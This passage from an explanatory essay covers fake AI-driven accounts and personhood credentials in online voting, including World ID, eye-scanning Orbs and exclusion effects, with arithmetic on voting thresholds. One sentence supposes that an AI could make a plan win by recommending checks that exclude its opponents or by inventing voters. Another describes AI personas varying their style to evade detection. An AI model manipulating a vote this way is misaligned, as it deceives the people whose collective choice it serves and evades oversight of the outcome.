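Swarms would also make it harder to estimate the share of fakes. Detection programs often look for accounts that behave too much alike, but AI personas can vary their habits and style. Schroeder and colleagues add that platforms may have little incentive to find fake accounts, because these inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue. Someone other than the platform should therefore do the sampling.

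### Proving that a voter is human

Personhood credentials are meant to exclude false identities at the start. Each is a digital proof that its holder is a real person, ideally one who has not already registered, and it need not reveal the holder's name. The issuer might be a government that already checks people's documents, or a private organisation that checks their physical features.

The most prominent private project is World, which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, co-founded. In July 2026 its foundation raised $52 million by selling digital tokens, to expand its World ID across services including Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*, 2026). By October it was also offering ways to verify AI agents and tools that let banks check for a live human (Singal, *World brings biometric proof of human to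 banking and AI agents*, 2026).

People in more than 150 countries can download World's identity app, but they can get its "Proof of Human" only by visiting an Orb, a device that scans their eyes (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026). Someone who lives far from an Orb, or doesn't want to give a private organisation a scan, can have the app and still be unable to use it to prove that they are human.

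Requiring government documents excludes other people. Schroeder and colleagues point out that millions of internet users have no official identification. They also warn that criminals can hijack verified accounts, and that real-name rules endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. They recommend letting people post anonymously once someone has verified them, and repeating the check from time to time. Even then, a credential can't show that its holder made up their own mind, since people can sell or lend their credentials. It also doesn't show that the holder lives in the right place or belongs to the group that is voting.

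A service that requires credentials may also change who is counted. If 25 of the 60 B-supporters can't get one, plan A wins by 40 to 35, although every vote comes from a real person and nobody has changed their mind. Plan A would have needed 21 fake supporters to win by fraud. An AI could therefore make plan A win either by recommending strict checks or by inventing voters.

Accepting several kinds of proof, such as an official document, an eye scan or a recommendation from existing members, would shut out fewer people but let in more fakes. The service could compensate by raising the threshold for change. If checks cut the share of fakes from 20% to 5%, a change would need more than 52.5% of all votes. If every fake opposed the change, it would need support from about 55% of genuine voters, compared with 75% when the share of fakes was 20%. Imperfect checks with a slightly higher threshold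 would probably treat people more fairly than a single strict test.

A credential for humans would reject a conscious digital mind with a real claim to vote, just as it would reject a fake account, because neither is human. If digital minds ever qualified for membership, the service would need a separate credential for them, and its issuer would have to decide whether 32 copies of one mind should get one credential or 32.
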